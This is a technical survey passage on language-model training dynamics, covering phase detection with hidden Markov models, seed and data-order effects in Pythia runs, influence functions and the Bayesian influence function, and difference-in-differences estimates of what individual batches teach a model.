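The fitting program starts with a guess at the centres, spreads and transition probabilities, and uses it to calculate how likely each state is at each checkpoint. It then uses those likelihoods to update the guess, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. The researchers must choose the number of states themselves. Elgaar and Amiri tried every number from 1 to 20 and chose five, which was best by two standard criteria that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters.

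### What random seeds change

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes. With the originals, this gives ten runs per size. Each takes 143,000 steps on 300 billion tokens of the Pile and has 154 checkpoints.

In these standard runs, the seed changes both the initial weights and the batches. It also changes the sequences within the batches, because the program shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences of 2,048 tokens. The team released six more models with 160 million parameters that separate the two sources, three that vary only the data seed and three that vary only the initial weights. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) included these variants and found that the most influential kinds of text shifted over training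 in a broadly consistent way.

The main PolyPythias comparison used the standard runs. These are the average steps at which they moved from one state to the next:

| Parameters | First move | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
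| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

At the four smaller sizes, all runs went through the states in the same order, and the reported spread around each average was at most 3,500 steps. At 410 million parameters, the spread was over 20,000 steps for the first three moves between states, even with two outlying runs excluded.

Those two runs skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one. Their loss spiked and their test scores fell suddenly. Someone with only one of these runs could have mistaken the collapse for a normal stage. The other eight runs show that it isn't, but they don't show whether the initial weights or the batches caused it, because both differed between runs. The variants that change only one of the two exist only at 160 million parameters.

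Runs that go through similar phases can also give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The score peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5, even though accuracy was mostly similar between runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predicted probabilities of five runs at each model size. The predictions became much more alike between steps 16 and 256, when the models were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more alike again. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were improving even while their predictions diverged.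 By the end, the runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the", but on rare words they were further apart than before training.

All these runs share a learning-rate schedule, so stages that appear in every run could still be caused by the schedule. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the early increase in the learning rate may have distorted the phases they found. In PolyPythias, the models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, close to the end of that increase. Repeating a few seeds with a longer increase would show whether the point of fastest change also moves later.

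### Three sorted orders against random order

Elgaar and Amiri went further and changed the mixture of data over time. They cut the Pile into sequences of 2,048 tokens and gave each sequence three scores:

- the average age at which people learn its words
- the average frequency of its words in everyday English
- verb variation, which is the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs

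They sorted the sequences from low to high on each score and compared the three sorted orders with a random one. They trained models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on all four orders. At 1 billion parameters, where a run took 5,700 GPU-hours, they compared only verb variation and random order. The longest runs covered 300 billion tokens. The architecture, learning rate, batch size and optimizer were the same across orders, and every order contained the same sequences.

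A low score does not always mean simple text. The word lists give unknown words a score of zero, so code and tables often come early. The end of the verb-variation order includes lists of verbs with translations.

Elgaar and Amiri fitted a single hidden Markov model to all the 14-million-parameter runs, which used three seeds per order. All four orders followed the same sequence of phases, even though the model could have given an order that produced unusual weights its own state. But the frequency order spent longer in phase P2, while the other two sorted orders spent longer in P3.

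Sorting the data therefore affected when the model moved from one phase to the next in this experiment, but did not create the phases. If sorting makes a transition happen earlier, that change in timing is data-driven, even though the transition would also have happened in random order.

Longer training revealed another difference. Small models can deteriorate late in training, when a few directions come to dominate the matrix that turns the model's internal state into word predictions. To track this, Elgaar and Amiri calculated

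$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{r}p_i\log(r\,p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the matrix's total strength in direction $i$ and $r$ is the number of directions. $H$ is zero if the directions are equally strong and rises as a few of them take over.

In random order, $H$ rose sharply late in training for models with up to 160 million parameters, and the loss got worse. The sorted orders avoided the sharp rise. At 410 million parameters, the order made little difference. It also made little difference in runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have missed the effect. Because the mixture was constant, the deterioration was intrinsic relative to that mixture, but it still depended on the order of the data.

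Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb-variation order for one model size, 31 million parameters. With the reversed order, the model was less accurate for most of training and did not show the original order's late advantage. $H$ rose earlier and higher than in the original order. The direction of sorting so affected accuracy, but both directions gave a lower final $H$ than random order.

### Skills that depend on the order

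The same runs differed on particular grammatical skills. Elgaar and Amiri used pairs of sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and checked which one the model assigned the higher probability. The table shows the difference from random order, in percentage points, after 300 billion tokens.

| Test and order | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question words that stand for an object, verb variation | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 | +8.8 |
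| "At least" and "at most", frequency | −26.4 | −0.5 | −31.7 | −14.8 | +3.5 | −14.0 |
| Words such as "ever" after "only", frequency | −2.4 | +12.0 | −34.2 | +17.3 | −14.7 | −4.4 |

The first row is the most convincing, because the gain is large at all three of the smallest sizes and then disappears. The third row changes sign four times, which suggests that much of it is noise. Elgaar and Amiri also picked out tests with large differences, which tends to exaggerate the typical effect. They found no consistent gain or loss when they sorted by the age at which people learn words.

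Order can still matter in larger models, even though these effects shrink with size. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* compares 6-billion-parameter models trained on web pages in either date order or shuffled order. They did equally well on general language tests, but the models trained in date order had more up-to-date knowledge and were better at linking facts to the right period. General tests alone would not have revealed these differences.

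On an artificial task, the order of the data can determine whether a model learns to solve new problems. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks repeatedly on the same small set of problems in arithmetic with remainders. With each of two fixed orders, accuracy on new problems reached 99.5% within 659 passes. With reshuffling before every pass, it was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Language models rarely repeat their text so often, so this result probably has little bearing on them, but it shows that the order of identical data can matter.

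### Phases on other data and in other architectures

Sorting changes when the model sees each kind of text, but the collection stays the same. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared models trained on two different collections, the Pile and OpenWebText. They studied 1,418 checkpoints of models with three architectures (transformer, Mamba and RWKV) and 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

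At each checkpoint, they measured the probability the model gave to about 78,000 words in sentences that were not in its training data. They then used regression to explain the logarithm of that probability with three quantities:

- how common the word is
- how likely it is after the previous four words, according to counts in a large text collection
- how similar its meaning is to the words before it

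All the models went through the same three phases. The influence of word frequency first rose to a peak, then fell while the influence of the previous four words increased, and finally both levelled off. When the influence of word frequency peaked, the three quantities explained 86–98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities, and later they still explained at least half.

The test words stayed fixed, so a change in measurement cannot explain the phases. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 new models, six of each of three architectures, on the same sequences at the same steps. From step 80, the log-probabilities of any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. The sequence of phases therefore does not depend on the details of the transformer architecture.

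However, models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia models, even though each of their steps covered about a quarter as many tokens. The data may have caused this difference, but the batch size and other settings also differed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the phases occur on both collections, but poor evidence about what determines their timing. It also covers a narrow kind of text, because the test sentences were in English and had no capital letters after the first word, which excludes most names.

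More specific abilities also tend to appear in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed 91 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital. For each model, they ranked the tasks by when accuracy first passed 80%. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81. It was 0.87 between Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size trained on very different shares of ordinary text and code.

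This is consistent with the differences in grammar, since two models can acquire skills in the same order and still end up with different scores. The result also depends on the definition of "acquired". Agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as acquired once a model first reached a given share of its own best score.

Together, these studies make it likely that broad phases will persist when the data changes moderately. They give much less reason to expect a particular skill to appear at the same step or reach the same level.

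### What a shared sequence of phases can miss

A five-phase map is very coarse. In the PolyPythias runs with 14 million parameters, the middle phases each last over 30,000 steps, or about 70 billion tokens. The three boundaries that Fehlauer and colleagues found, at steps 16, 256 and 2,000, all fall within the first phase. A new data mixture could cause a real change over a few thousand steps without altering the map.

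The method can also find a shared sequence of states when the underlying change is smooth. If a weight statistic rose steadily in every run, a hidden Markov model with five states would cut the rise into five consecutive pieces, and every run would pass through them in the same order. The two outlying PolyPythias runs show that the method can detect an unusual path, but a shared sequence alone does not prove that training has five distinct stages.

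The choice of statistics is a more serious limit. Shuffling the rows and columns of every weight matrix, along with the biases, would usually break the network, but it would change only two of the 14 statistics, the ones that use the sum of the diagonal entries. The statistics therefore contain little information about which component does what. For example, the smallest model's late deterioration in random order did not appear as a separate phase on the map.

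A model can retain traces of its data's order that such averages would probably miss. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a language model with about a billion parameters on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a fact came from the first set or the last, with about 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the sets were mixed from the start, it did no better than chance. To find such traces, researchers need measurements tied to particular data, such as separate probe sets or the refined learning coefficients.

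Because sorting by words also sorts by source, Elgaar and Amiri cannot tell whether the grammatical differences came from the vocabulary, the sources or both. Sorting within each source, while keeping the mixture of sources constant, would help. However, the change of sources makes the experiment a stronger test of whether phases depend on the data. The sequence of phases stayed the same despite large shifts in the mixture, although no one can say which part of those shifts affected the skills.

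Reordering cannot show the effect of material that none of the runs contains. Every sorted run used the same Pile sequences as the random run. If a developer adds a new language or a large set of reasoning examples, a run on the old data in another order is the wrong comparison. Michaelov and colleagues' two collections offer a closer comparison, but each model trained on only one of them. To measure the effect of new material added partway through training, researchers still need a branch that continues without it.

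## Tracing a change to training examples with influence functions

Branches and reordered runs show whether a change in the data altered a model, but not which examples were responsible. Training-data attribution, usually done with influence functions, estimates how much particular examples affected a model's behaviour. If a new ability depends mainly on examples from the new part of the stream, the change is probably data-driven. Influence functions were designed for fully trained models and must be adapted for use partway through a run.

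### The classical influence function

Suppose training minimises the sum of the losses on all examples, and each example $i$ counts with a weight $\beta_i$, normally 1. Raising one example's weight slightly moves the minimum $w^*$. The influence of example $i$ on a measured quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on a test question, is the rate at which $\phi$ then changes:

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi)=\frac{\partial \phi(w^*)}{\partial\beta_i}=-\nabla\phi(w^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*).$$

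Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The more sharply the total loss curves in a direction, the less a single example can move the minimum along it. If $\phi$ is a loss, a negative score means the example helps reduce it.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and two training examples with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w-3)^2$. The total loss is lowest at $w=2$, where its second derivative is 4 and the first example's gradient is 2. Giving the first example a small extra weight $\epsilon$ therefore moves the minimum by about $-\epsilon/2$, toward 1. A test question with loss $w^2$ has gradient 4 at $w=2$, so the first example's influence on that loss is $4 \times (-1/2) = -2$.

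Now suppose training has only reached $w=0$. The first example's gradient is −2, and the formula gives a shift of $+\epsilon/2$, which has the opposite sign to the minimum's actual shift. Both examples still pull the weight upward, so the formula does not describe how the minimum would move. Most checkpoints from the middle of a run have this problem.

The Hessian causes a second problem. If a weight has no effect on the loss, the curvature in that direction is zero, and inverting $H$ would mean dividing by zero. Neural networks have many such directions. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant to every curvature, but in nearly flat directions the score then depends mostly on the constant. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes also change what the score estimates. It no longer matches the effect of leaving an example out and retraining,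 which is what most users want to know.

### Averaging over nearby weights

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) needs neither a minimum nor a Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, developed a local version for single checkpoints. They replace $\phi(w^*)$ with the average of $\phi$ over weights near the checkpoint, using the same kind of distribution as for the local learning coefficient:

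$$p(w)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_i\beta_i\ell_i(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big).$$

Extra weight on an example makes nearby weights with a high loss on it less likely. Differentiating the average gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i]+\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi).$$

The first term comes from the exponential, and the second comes from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A training example therefore helps with a test question if their losses tend to rise and fall together as the weights vary.

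In the one-weight model with negligible $\gamma$, the nearby weights follow a bell curve around 2 with variance 1/4. The BIF for the test question is −2.125, compared with a classical score of −2. The extra −0.125 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula leaves out. Kreer and colleagues show that the BIF and the classical score agree to leading order wherever the classical score is valid.

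To estimate the BIF at a checkpoint, researchers reuse the sampler from the learning coefficient:

1. Start a copy of the model at the checkpoint and run SGLD on batches from a chosen sampling dataset.
2. At each step, run the altered model on every candidate training example and every test question, and record the losses.
3. Repeat this with several chains and pool the records.
4. For each pair of candidate and question, compute the covariance of the recorded losses and reverse its sign.

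Dividing by the two standard deviations gives a normalised score between −1 and 1, which stops examples with highly variable losses from dominating. In a language model, the loss on each token can be recorded separately with almost no overhead. Some charts show the correlation without reversing its sign, so the direction that means "helpful" differs between charts.

An example that the model has not yet trained on has a weight of 0 instead of 1. Lee and colleagues take the same derivative at a weight of 0, where it measures how the model would respond if the example were introduced. The procedure is the same because the examples in step 2 don't have to belong to the sampling dataset in step 1. A researcher can therefore score new code examples on the last checkpoint before any code enters the training stream.

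The sampling dataset has to stay fixed along the run, because otherwise a switch in the stream could change every score just by changing how it is measured. Even then, each checkpoint has its own neighbourhood of weights, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) treats scores along a run as a series of comparisons within each checkpoint. On a stream, this means comparing old and new examples at the same checkpoint, then following the difference over time.

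Kreer and colleagues tested the scores by retraining small image classifiers on many random subsets of the data. The BIF predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation of the classical score. It did worse on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling. In a benchmark with few test questions, the BIF was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for the largest models, because EK-FAC must first approximate the Hessian.

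### Why influence peaks at a transition

Suppose the nearby weights fall into two groups, an old solution $A$ and a new solution $B$, and that $B$ has probability $p$. Let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which example $i$'s average loss falls from $A$ to $B$. The law of total covariance then gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j)=(1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}_A(\ell_i,\ell_j)+p\,\mathrm{Cov}_B(\ell_i,\ell_j)+p(1-p)\,\Delta_i\Delta_j.$$

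The first two terms average the covariances within each solution. The third term arises because both losses depend on which solution the weights belong to. Each loss falls by its own $\Delta$ with probability $p$, and a yes-or-no event with that probability has variance $p(1-p)$.

If the losses on two examples fall by 0.4 and 0.6, the third term is 0.06 at $p=0.5$, 0.022 at $p=0.9$, and zero when either solution has all the probability. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and the peak is largest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most.

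The same term can reverse the sign of the influence. Suppose the two examples compete slightly within each solution, with a covariance of −0.03 in both:

| Probability of new solution | Third term | BIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | +0.028 |
| 0.10 | 0.022 | +0.008 |
| 0.50 | 0.060 | −0.030 |
| 0.90 | 0.022 | +0.008 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | +0.028 |

Each example seems to harm the other, then help it, then harm it again, although the relation within each solution never changes. A sign flip can also be permanent if the covariance is positive in the old solution and negative in the new one.

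None of this requires a new kind of data. In the earlier example from singular learning theory, Bayesian learning switched between two solutions after about 4,200 examples from a single distribution. By the same approximation, $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between about 3,900 and 4,400 examples, so the peak in influence would be brief.

The derivation assumes that the sampler visits both solutions. With strong localisation it may stay in one, and then the third term disappears. Lee and colleagues regard the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as the main weakness of the theory, so the experiments are important.

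### Removing one object at different times

Lee and colleagues first tested the theory on the small linear network that learns to tell animals from plants and later dogs from cats. It learned 15 features of eight objects in 10,000 passes through the data. To measure influence directly, they left out one object, retrained the network from the start and compared the losses on the other objects throughout training. The BIF produced similar curves, including the changes of sign, as did an exact calculation from the linear network's formula.

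The published BIF curves slightly overstate the agreement, because they use the sampler settings that correlated best with the retraining results. For a large model, nobody has a full set of retrained runs to tune against.

They also removed "dog" for only 100 passes at a time, starting at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed "cat" the most. Removing it around pass 6,000 helped "cat" the most, because the network was then learning to tell the two apart. The critical period for "sparrow" came earlier. These times matched the peaks in the BIF. They added up the loss differences only during each removal, so the experiment does not show how long the effects lasted.

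The same intervention had opposite effects 3,000 passes apart, even though the network's data never changed. A change in an example's influence is therefore not evidence that the data changed.

### When induction patterns matter

Language models show similar shifts. Lee and colleagues measured influence between kinds of tokens in the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, which trained on randomly ordered text from the Pile. Tokens in induction patterns, where a pair of neighbouring tokens appears again later in the text, began to influence one another more strongly around step 128. This influence grew for about 30,000 steps and then weakened. The influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful.

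The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so the team trained another Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeated the first. As induction heads formed, the influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose sharply, while the influence between other parts stayed low. The heads' scores started to rise slightly before this influence did, so in this run the BIF confirmed the transition but gave no advance warning of it.

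The next experiment tested whether timing matters. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 3 million parameters for 15,000 steps and multiplied the loss on induction patterns by four during one 500-step window. Every run had the same starting weights and data order.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 or 1,000–1,500 | Formed late or never became stable |
| 2,000–2,500 | Formed at about the usual time, and their score stayed high for longer |
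| 3,000–3,500, 4,000–4,500 or 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner |

The heads formed around step 7,000 without extra weight and as early as step 5,000 with it. In the unaltered run, the BIF between induction tokens fell slowly for the first 2,000 steps and then faster, so the extra weight helped while these tokens were quickly becoming more useful to one another. Each window had only one run, so the size of each effect is uncertain, and a different initialization might move the boundaries.

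*Patterning* reports a related experiment that changed the weights for the whole run, with four models per setting. Ignoring the loss on tokens associated with the induction circuit almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while doubling or quadrupling it made them form sooner. This need not contradict the harm from early extra weight in Lee and colleagues' experiment, because the *Patterning* models kept the extra weight through the later period in which it helped, and the two experiments chose their tokens differently.

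The same new data could therefore speed up an ability if added to the stream at one step and delay it if added at another. Suppose a developer adds highly repetitive text at step 4,000, and induction heads form at step 5,000 instead of 7,000. The heads would have formed without the text, so only their timing is data-driven. Adding the text at step 1,000 might have delayed them.

### Tracing a circuit to its data

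*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a circuit needs particular data. It modifies the classical influence function so that the gradients and Hessian cover only the weights of one attention head, and $\phi$ measures that head's behavior instead of the model's loss. For an induction head, $\phi$ is how strongly the head raises the score of the token that should be copied.

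Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters and saved frequent checkpoints while induction heads were forming. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the top 100,000. Many contained repetitive XML, LaTeX, code or apparent gibberish. Training without the gradients of the selected sequences delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating those sequences made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random sequences had little effect.

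The effect was weaker when the team duplicated other sequences that had the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens and came from similar sources, so the method does more than find repetition.

The high-scoring sequences were spread evenly over the period, although the head developed abruptly. The team then replaced those from steps 1,400–1,500 with high-scoring sequences from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked whichever period they came from, and clearly better than random ones. The head also kept developing when the team ignored a random 95% of all the sequences, which left about 51 of the 1,024 in each batch.

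Chen and colleagues conclude that the head develops through steady accumulation, and that the high-scoring sequences mainly affect how fast. Another possibility is that the head can't use data that has been there all along until other parts of the network develop, such as the heads that attend to the previous token. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but neither involves a change in the data. The 95% result is also less surprising than it sounds, because ignoring random sequences leaves the mixture the same, and Adam rescales its updates, so they need not shrink in proportion.

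*Patterning* found that removing nearly all the relevant tokens did prevent induction heads from forming. The model needed this kind of data, but it didn't need particular examples or a sudden increase in the amount. If an ability depends on a kind of data that has been in the stream from the beginning, the ability's abrupt appearance is weak evidence that something new in the stream caused it.

The score covers only direct effects on the chosen head and misses data that acts through other heads. In the 160-million-parameter model, the interventions weakened some induction heads while strengthening others, so someone watching one head could wrongly conclude that removing the data had destroyed the mechanism when it had only moved to other heads.

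Chen and colleagues traced induction heads in larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain them. Tracing alone took 384 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model. The evidence from removing training examples is therefore limited to models with at most 160 million parameters.

### When high scores point to the wrong examples

A high influence score can reflect an incidental similarity between a training example and a test question. To measure how often this happens, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that had a chosen property. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on those sentences got right, and checked whether influence functions ranked such sentences highly.

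The share of the ten highest-ranked examples that had the right property varied widely. It was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 30% in the largest model for words such as "himself". A simple word search found the right sentences for those words every time. For facts, the share was at most 35% with one training collection and 26% with Wikipedia.

Many of the other high-ranked examples were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". But on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and only 19% mentioned both. If a new part of the stream stated that Paris is the capital of France, the top examples might well include old sentences that mention only Paris. Their position in the stream would then be weak evidence of where the model learned the fact.

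These tests used finished models and approximations of the classical score, so they don't show how well the BIF would work partway through training. They also show how hard it can be to isolate the right data, since removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy on those facts by less than four percentage points.

Influence scores can also depend on chance. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) point out in *f-INE* that an example may seem critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. They proposed a score that tests whether an example's effect can be distinguished from the randomness of training, and used it to find examples planted in the instruction data of an 8-billion-parameter model.

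Scoring examples one at a time also misses the effects of groups. If a stream contains a thousand nearly identical pages, removing one changes almost nothing, but removing all of them might eliminate an ability. Scoring and removing similar examples as a group is therefore safer.

### Testing whether new examples caused a change

Suppose a developer adds code to a stream at step 20,000, and by step 22,000 the model has become much better at closing nested brackets. A researcher can combine attribution and removal as follows:

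1. Fix a set of bracket questions and the score that will count as having the ability.
2. Draw equal numbers of candidates from the old mixture and the new code. If the source made no difference, about half of the highest-scoring candidates would then be new.
3. Score both groups at several checkpoints, from before step 20,000 to the end of the improvement, using the same sampled weights for both groups at each checkpoint.
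4. Use the scores to identify the kinds of example that seem to matter, such as code with deep nesting, and find all such examples in the stream.
5. Retrain from step 20,000 without the high-scoring new examples, then without the high-scoring old ones, and then without an equal number of random ones. Fill the gaps with other text from the same source, so that the batch size and the mixture stay the same.
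6. Compare when each run reaches the chosen score, and repeat with other random seeds if possible.

| Highest-scoring examples | Effect of removing them | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly new | Ability comes much later or not at all | The new data caused it or brought it forward |
| Mostly new | No more than random removal | The scores are wrong, or other examples can take their place |
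| Old and new alike | A similar short delay for either group | Intrinsic development, which either kind of data can support |
| Mostly old | A delay only when the old examples are missing | The model has begun to use data it has long been receiving |

In the second case, the researcher should remove all the new code, which is the same as running the old-data branch. The last case also needs that branch, because new code may have taught the model something that let it learn from old examples for the first time. The old examples would then get high influence scores even though the ability would not have appeared without the new code.

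## Estimating what a batch changed when it was trained on

An influence score describes how a checkpoint would respond to an example, regardless of when, or whether, the model trained on it. Other methods compare the model before and after the step at which a batch arrived, then follow the difference through later checkpoints. These methods suit a changing stream because the developer knows when each kind of data arrived.

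### Trained text against untrained text

A model usually predicts a batch better after training on it, but other batches would have taught it some of the same things. Economists have a similar problem when they evaluate a policy while everyone's income is rising. They use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated one. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister et al., 2024) applies this method to language models, using a batch as the treated group and held-out text that the model never trains on as the untreated group.

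Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood, at checkpoint $c$, of the batch that the model trains on at step $g$. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text, so higher is better. Let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the same average for the held-out text. The estimated effect of the batch on its own text is

$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

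Suppose a batch's average log-likelihood per token rises from −2.90 to −2.70, while that of held-out text rises from −2.92 to −2.80. The batch gained 0.20 and the held-out text gained 0.12, so the batch-specific effect is 0.08. The remaining 0.12, or 60% of the batch's gain, is the general trend. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.10, which is too high because the batch was slightly easier from the start.

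Subtracting the earlier scores also reduces noise if each text's scores before and after training correlate above 0.5. Suppose log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.5 across texts, the correlation is 0.95, and a researcher compares 100 trained texts with 2,000 held-out ones. Subtracting the earlier scores then gives a standard error of 0.016, compared with 0.051 when using only the final scores. An effect of 0.08 would be clear after the subtraction, but could easily be chance without it.

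The estimate depends on two assumptions. *Parallel trends* means that without training on the batch, the model would have improved as much on the batch's text, on average, as it did on the held-out text. The held-out text may be harder, as long as this holds. Random shuffling ensures parallel trends, because the batch and the held-out text are then random samples from one distribution. *No anticipation* means that a batch has no effect before the model trains on it.

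### How long a batch's effect lasts

Lesci and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the deduplicated Pile. The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they treated all the batches between two checkpoints as one group. They sampled 100 sequences from each group and 2,000 from held-out text, and followed both through the first pass over the data, up to step 95,000.

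Training on a group had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate was high. Many of these effects were no longer statistically detectable by the end of the pass, and the strongest remaining effects came from the groups trained on last. Effects were stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and none persisted in the smallest. Effects that persisted levelled off after about 25,000 steps.

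Lesci and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule explains the pattern, because large updates write new text into the weights strongly but also overwrite what was there. If so, a developer who lowers the learning rate when a new mixture arrives will see the model retain more of each batch, and could wrongly credit the new data. The pattern over time was similar across model sizes, and the 410-million-parameter model's pattern was a good predictor of the largest model's, so a small pilot run can help with planning.

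With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the model has trained on the average sequence about 500 steps before researchers first measure it. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) found in *Train Once, Answer All* that a batch's likelihood jumps immediately after training and that the model then loses much of the gain, so sparse checkpoints miss the peak. But measuring after a single step would be too early, because with Adam's usual settings only about 10% of a batch's gradient enters the weights at its own step. The running average of gradients spreads the rest over later steps, and about 65% has entered after ten steps.

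Bordt and Pawelczyk also reduced the number of training runs such experiments need. They inserted data for ten experiments into one run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its 210 billion training tokens. Benchmark questions inserted four times inflated the final model's accuracy on them by about one percentage point, and questions inserted 144 times inflated it by 19 points. They used short runs of continued training to check whether one experiment's data affected another's result, and found that any effect was negligible. Someone planning a stream could insert marked examples at chosen steps in the same way, without a separate run for each experiment.

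### Withholding part of each slice

When the training stream changes, held-out text from the old distribution is a poor control for new data. Suppose code enters a stream of web text at step 20,000. A researcher measures the model's log-likelihood on one code batch just before training on it and again 1,000 steps later, and does the same for three possible controls. The log-likelihoods are invented.

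| Text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code batch the model trained on | −1.80 | −1.40 | +0.40 |
| Held-out web text | −2.80 | −2.82 | −0.02 |
| Withheld code from the same source | −1.80 | −1.46 | +0.34 |
| The same withheld code, scored in a branch without code | −1.80 | −1.78 | +0.02 |

The batch seems to have an effect of 0.42 when web text is the control, but the effect is 0.06 when withheld code is the control. The web text estimate is wrong because the model was also learning about code from all the other code batches. This improved its performance on this batch but not on the web text, so the two trends were not parallel.

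A random part of each incoming slice (the data that arrive in one period) can serve as a control if it is withheld before the model trains on any of the slice. The withheld part has the same distribution as the rest, so the model's performance on the two would improve equally on average if it trained on neither. The split should be by whole documents, with no near-copies on opposite sides, because otherwise the model trains on parts of the control. The withheld documents also have to stay out of later slices, which takes some care when old web pages reappear.

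If no data was withheld from training, later batches in the same slice can partly substitute as controls until the model trains on them, provided the order within the slice is random. This works for short-lived effects but not for long ones, because no controls remain once the model has trained on the whole slice.

The 0.06 measures only the effect of training on these particular examples. Adding code to the stream improved the withheld code too, and the subtraction removes any improvement the two share. Measuring the full effect of adding code requires the last row of the table, a branch that continues without code. In that branch, the withheld code improved by 0.02, which is intrinsic development. Adding code to the stream improved the withheld code by another 0.32, and training on the batch itself added 0.06. Together these make up the full 0.40. A researcher who had only the withheld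 slice for comparison would find the 0.06 and might conclude that the new data hardly mattered, when they caused 95% of the improvement.

Loss on the control text can also rise. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the loss on a string left out of training first falls as the model learns the language, then rises as the model memorises other strings. The gap in loss between trained and untrained text can therefore widen even when the loss on the trained text does not change. This is most likely when a developer repeats a small collection many times. Reporting both changes in loss, as well as their difference, shows when this has happened.

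### Following gradients through the run

Difference-in-differences measures what a batch did for its own text. To find out what it did for something else, such as a set of bracket questions, researchers can add up its effects on that test along the run. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method for this called TracIn. Let $g_t(x)$ be the gradient, at step $t$, of the loss on an example $x$. If the model trains on one example per step, the score of a training example $z$ for a test example $z'$ is

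$$\sum_{t\in S(z)}\eta_t\;g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z'),$$

where $S(z)$ is the set of steps at which the model trained on $z$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Each term approximates how far that step lowered the test loss. If the two gradients point in similar directions, an update that helps with $z$ also helps with $z'$, and the score is positive. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in test loss per step had a correlation of 0.978.

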